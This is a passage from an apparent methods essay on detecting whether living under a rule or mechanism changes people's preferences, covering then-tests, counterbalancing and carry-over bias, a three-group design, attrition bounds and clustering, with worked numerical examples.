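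Of the three, reprioritisation is closest to a change of preference. Recalibration may leave a person's ranking of outcomes unchanged. A player who has just had a terrible referee might raise her rating of a mediocre one from 5 to 7 and still rank all the referees in the same order. Asking people to choose between two rules avoids much of this problem, because a player who has started giving higher ratings will usually rate both rules higher.

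*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 150 studies in which researchers tested for 4,868 effects and found response shift in 16.3 per cent. Recalibration effects were typically 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and changes in priorities or concepts rarely exceeded 0.15. These effects are small, but a change in approval may be small too.

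The most common way to look for recalibration is the "then-test", in which people rate their current selves after a programme and also re-rate their earlier selves, so that both ratings should use the same standard. Howard and colleagues proposed it after a 1979 study in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to make them less so, although they said in interviews that it had helped. The researchers suspected that the participants were now judging themselves by a different standard.

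The two methods can give very different results. In *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026) followed people who had surgery on a torn knee ligament. Before the operation, patients scored their symptoms at 64 on average, where 100 is best. Two years later their average score was 82, but they now rated their condition before surgery at 47. The average improvement was about 17 points using the original scores and about 34 using the then-test.

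The then-test assumes that people remember their earlier condition accurately. McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary patient named Bill. He rated his health at 3 out of 10 before an operation and at 5 six months later, an improvement of 2. Looking back, he rates his earlier health at 9, which implies a decline of 4. But he also remembers his original answer as a 6, which is 3 points too high. Subtracting those 3 points from the 9 leaves a decline of 1.

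McPhail and Haines applied the same correction to 101 older hospital patients. The original scores and the then-test disagreed by a medically important amount for 83.2 per cent of them before the correction, but for only 7.9 per cent after it, so most of the apparent response shift looked like faulty memory. But the correction may go too far. If patients can't remember an old answer and work it out from how they now think they felt, the correction also removes any real change in their standards. In *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients*, the measures of recall bias and response shift overlapped considerably.

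Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, had 24 cancer patients think aloud as they answered. Patients referred to the same period as in their original pretest, and described their condition in a similar way, in only 60 of 162 then-test (retrospective pretest) answers. One man was supposed to rate the week before his radiotherapy began but described his life before the cancer diagnosis.

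Researchers can also have people rate the same written description at different times. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) compares 11 methods, including this one. In a study of sharing rules, the description might be a round in which one player ends with 22 coins and the others with 12. People don't have to remember anything, and the outcome they rate is identical each time. A change in one rating could still be recalibration. A change in priorities is more likely if people reverse their ranking of two such descriptions more often than they would by chance.

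### Trying both rules

Democratic AI varied the order of its two referees between groups, a precaution called counterbalancing. Counterbalancing does not isolate any of the four reasons for a change in approval, and it can fail if playing under one rule affects how people respond to the next.

Suppose that people rate each rule straight after playing under it. Newcomers give rule A a 6 and rule B a 5. People who have already played under A find B disappointing and give it 4.2, but playing under B first has no effect on ratings of A. In the first round, A leads by 1 point. In the second it leads by 1.8, and the average of the two rounds is 1.4. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, point out that varying the order removes this "carry-over" only if it is equally strong in both directions. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*,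 give the size of the error:

average difference = true difference + (carry-over gap) / 2

Here the carry-over gap is 0.8, so the average is 0.4 too high. The first round alone still gives the right answer, because at that stage the study is an ordinary randomised comparison of two groups.

Many researchers test for a carry-over gap and average the two rounds if they don't find one. Liu and Zhang show that this is unsafe because the test can miss sizeable gaps. In one survey experiment that asked about spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", researchers could reliably detect a wording effect of 0.20 points on a three-point scale, but not a carry-over gap smaller than 0.34. With a true gap of 0.19, the usual procedure's 95 per cent intervals would contain the right answer only 43 per cent of the time. Liu and Zhang recommend reporting how large the gap would have to be to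 overturn the conclusion. In eight papers they checked, that gap averaged 1.17 times the estimated effect, while the estimated gaps averaged about a third of the effect.

Democratic AI's players voted only once, after both games, so there is no first-round vote to fall back on.

Counterbalancing is also poorly suited to finding changed preferences. In medicine, according to *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023), researchers mostly use it for treatments whose effects vanish when patients stop taking them. A lasting change in what people want is a carry-over effect, which researchers using this method treat as contamination. Ho and Min suggest leaving a "washout" period between conditions, which would help with tiredness or a bad mood but not with a new set of values. Researchers could instead add groups that play under A twice or under B twice, which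 the standard version leaves out. They could then compare people who played under A and then B with people who played under B twice, to measure how the first game affected them.

### Three groups choose between two rules

Researchers can measure the overall effect of living under a mechanism by randomly assigning some people to it and comparing them with people who are not. News, the passing of time and repeated questions should affect both groups alike. But the difference between the groups still combines the effects of better outcomes, learning and new values.

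Including a group that is fully informed about the rules but never lives under them helps to separate some of the effects of learning from changed preferences. For example, researchers could divide 1,500 people at random into three groups of 500. One group lives under rule A for a year, another lives under rule B, and the third lives under neither but studies everything known about both, including results from earlier trials. Everyone then chooses which rule a new community should have.

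| Group | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Lived under A | 62% | 38% |
| Lived under B | 45% | 55% |
| Informed only | 50% | 50% |

People living under A prefer A by a comfortable margin, and people living under B prefer B by a smaller one. A designer who polled only one of these groups would report a victory for the rule that group lives under. The informed group is evenly split.

Support for A is 12 points higher among people who lived under it than among people who only read about it. The standard error of that gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

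√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 500) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 6 to 18 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The 5-point gap between the B group and the informed group is less certain. Its interval runs from 11 points in B's favour to 1 point in A's, so living under B may have had no effect.

Even the 12-point gap is not a measure of changed values, because people learn things from experience that a report can't teach them. Someone can read that a rule requires three hours of paperwork a year without knowing how much she will resent it. People may also have grown attached to A, or be making the best of a rule they couldn't avoid. Others may have come to care more about equality. Asking about a new community helps a little, since people then have no reason to count the money and effort they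 themselves have spent adapting to A.

The informed group may also know less than it seems to, because reading takes effort and one vote in 500 rarely decides the outcome. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) proposes that voters first bet on the margin of the vote, with generous rewards for accuracy. To predict how others will vote, a person has to find out what there is to like or dislike about each option, and she may learn what she wants in the process. The paper shows that, under strong assumptions, such a vote can come close to the choice that fully informed people would make. But each person in its model has a fixed value for each option, which she can discover with some effort. Betting could therefore bring the informed group closer to what its members would want with full knowledge, but it couldn't reveal what a year under A would lead them to want.

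### Measuring preferences separately

Researchers could find out how much of the 12 points comes from changed values by measuring distributive preferences, meaning how people rank different ways of sharing money. Before and after the year, each participant could choose between 16 coins for herself and 16 for each of three strangers, or 22 for herself and 12 for each of them. Like the contribution schedules that Engl and colleagues used, this choice doesn't depend on what she expects others to do.

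Suppose that 40 per cent of each group chose the even split at the start. A year later the figure is still 40 per cent in the informed group but has risen to 50 per cent among people who lived under A. In the informed group, 68 per cent of those who choose the even split support A, compared with 38 per cent of the others, which gives the overall figure:

0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 38 = 50

If the people who lived under A differed from the informed group only in how many chose the even split, their support for A would be

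0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × 38 = 53

On these figures, the change in distributive preferences accounts for 3 of the 12 points, and the other 9 have some other cause. Allowing only for the margin of error in the rise from 40 to 50 per cent, the estimate of 3 points has a range of about 1 to 5.

The calculation assumes that a person who has recently come to favour the even split supports A as strongly as someone who has always favoured that split. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because the researchers randomly assigned rules, not preferences. The remaining 9 points also can't all be attributed to learning, because a year under A might have changed how much people value privacy or how willing they are to follow orders, and a choice about coins wouldn't measure either.

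Researchers could explain more of the remainder by measuring beliefs. They might ask everyone to predict what people earn under each rule and pay a bonus for accuracy. If the A group expected higher earnings under A than the informed group did, that belief would explain some of its extra support, whether or not the belief was correct. Any extra support left after accounting for beliefs and distributive choices would most likely reflect attachment, knowledge that is hard to put into words, or unmeasured values.

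### After exposure ends

Suppose the year ends, everyone returns to the same ordinary rules, and the researchers repeat all their questions six months later. Members of the A group no longer receive A's payments or have neighbours who behave as A encourages them to. If their extra support for A has fallen from 12 points to 2, most of it probably depended on those circumstances, although forgetting what they had learned could also explain the fall. If the gap is still 12 points, current circumstances can't explain it, but both learning and changed values could, since people tend to keep both. Repeating the coin choices would show whether the change in distributive preferences had lasted.

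Researchers often can't end exposure. The crossover trial mentioned above tested drugs to prevent HIV, and its researchers left no gap between treatments because withholding protection from people at risk would have been unethical. Governments can't easily suspend a tax or a court system for six months to see what citizens think without it. Stockholm's short pause before its referendum was a rare exception.

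### People who drop out

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may become less comparable as people drop out. Of the 1,227 people in the kidney study who passed its attention checks, only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. In a study of a mechanism, those who stay may be more patient than those who leave, or like the mechanism more.

Suppose that 50 of the 500 people assigned to A leave during the year, and that 62 per cent of the remaining 450 (279 people) support it. Support in the whole group would be 55.8 per cent if all 50 leavers would have opposed A, and 65.8 per cent if all of them would have supported it. A's lead over an informed group that lost nobody is therefore between 5.8 and 15.8 points, before allowing for chance. If 97 people had left and all of them would have opposed A, there would be no lead. With losses as heavy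 as the kidney study's by the third session, support for A could be anywhere from 20 to 87 per cent, so the study would show almost nothing.

Researchers can narrow the range by paying people who drop out to answer the final questions anyway. They should also report how many people dropped out of each group and what those people had said at the start. If A drives away twice as many people as B, they should report that as a finding about A.

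### People who influence each other

The intervals above treat each person as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable for people reading alone, but people who live under a rule together watch, copy and argue with one another. When members of a group resemble each other, 500 people provide less information than 500 strangers would. The equivalent number of independent people is roughly

500 / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

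where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. If people live under A in groups of four and ρ is 0.3, the 500 are worth about 263. The interval for the 12-point gap then widens from 6–18 to 5–19, which changes little.

Larger groups are a much bigger problem. If all 500 people live in one town, a ρ of just 0.02 makes them equivalent to 46 independent people. The interval would run from about −3 to 27 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With only one town, the researchers couldn't even estimate ρ, because they couldn't separate the rule's effect from anything else peculiar to the town. They would need to randomly assign many towns to each rule and compare the towns, which is expensive when a mechanism is meant to govern a whole country.

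Influence can also spread between groups. Standard analyses assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's answers. Ho and Min state this assumption explicitly, as do Jordan and colleagues. If members of the informed group have friends living under A, they may pick up some of those friends' enthusiasm. The gap between the groups would then shrink, and the study would understate the effect of A.

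Members of a group influence one another, which makes it harder to tell what changed any one of them. A player might become more generous because the rule taught her to value fairness, or because her partners were kind to her. In a laboratory game, researchers could give some players computer-controlled partners that contribute the same amounts under either rule, and tell the players so. If those players' coin choices still changed more under rule A than under rule B, kinder partners couldn't be the reason.
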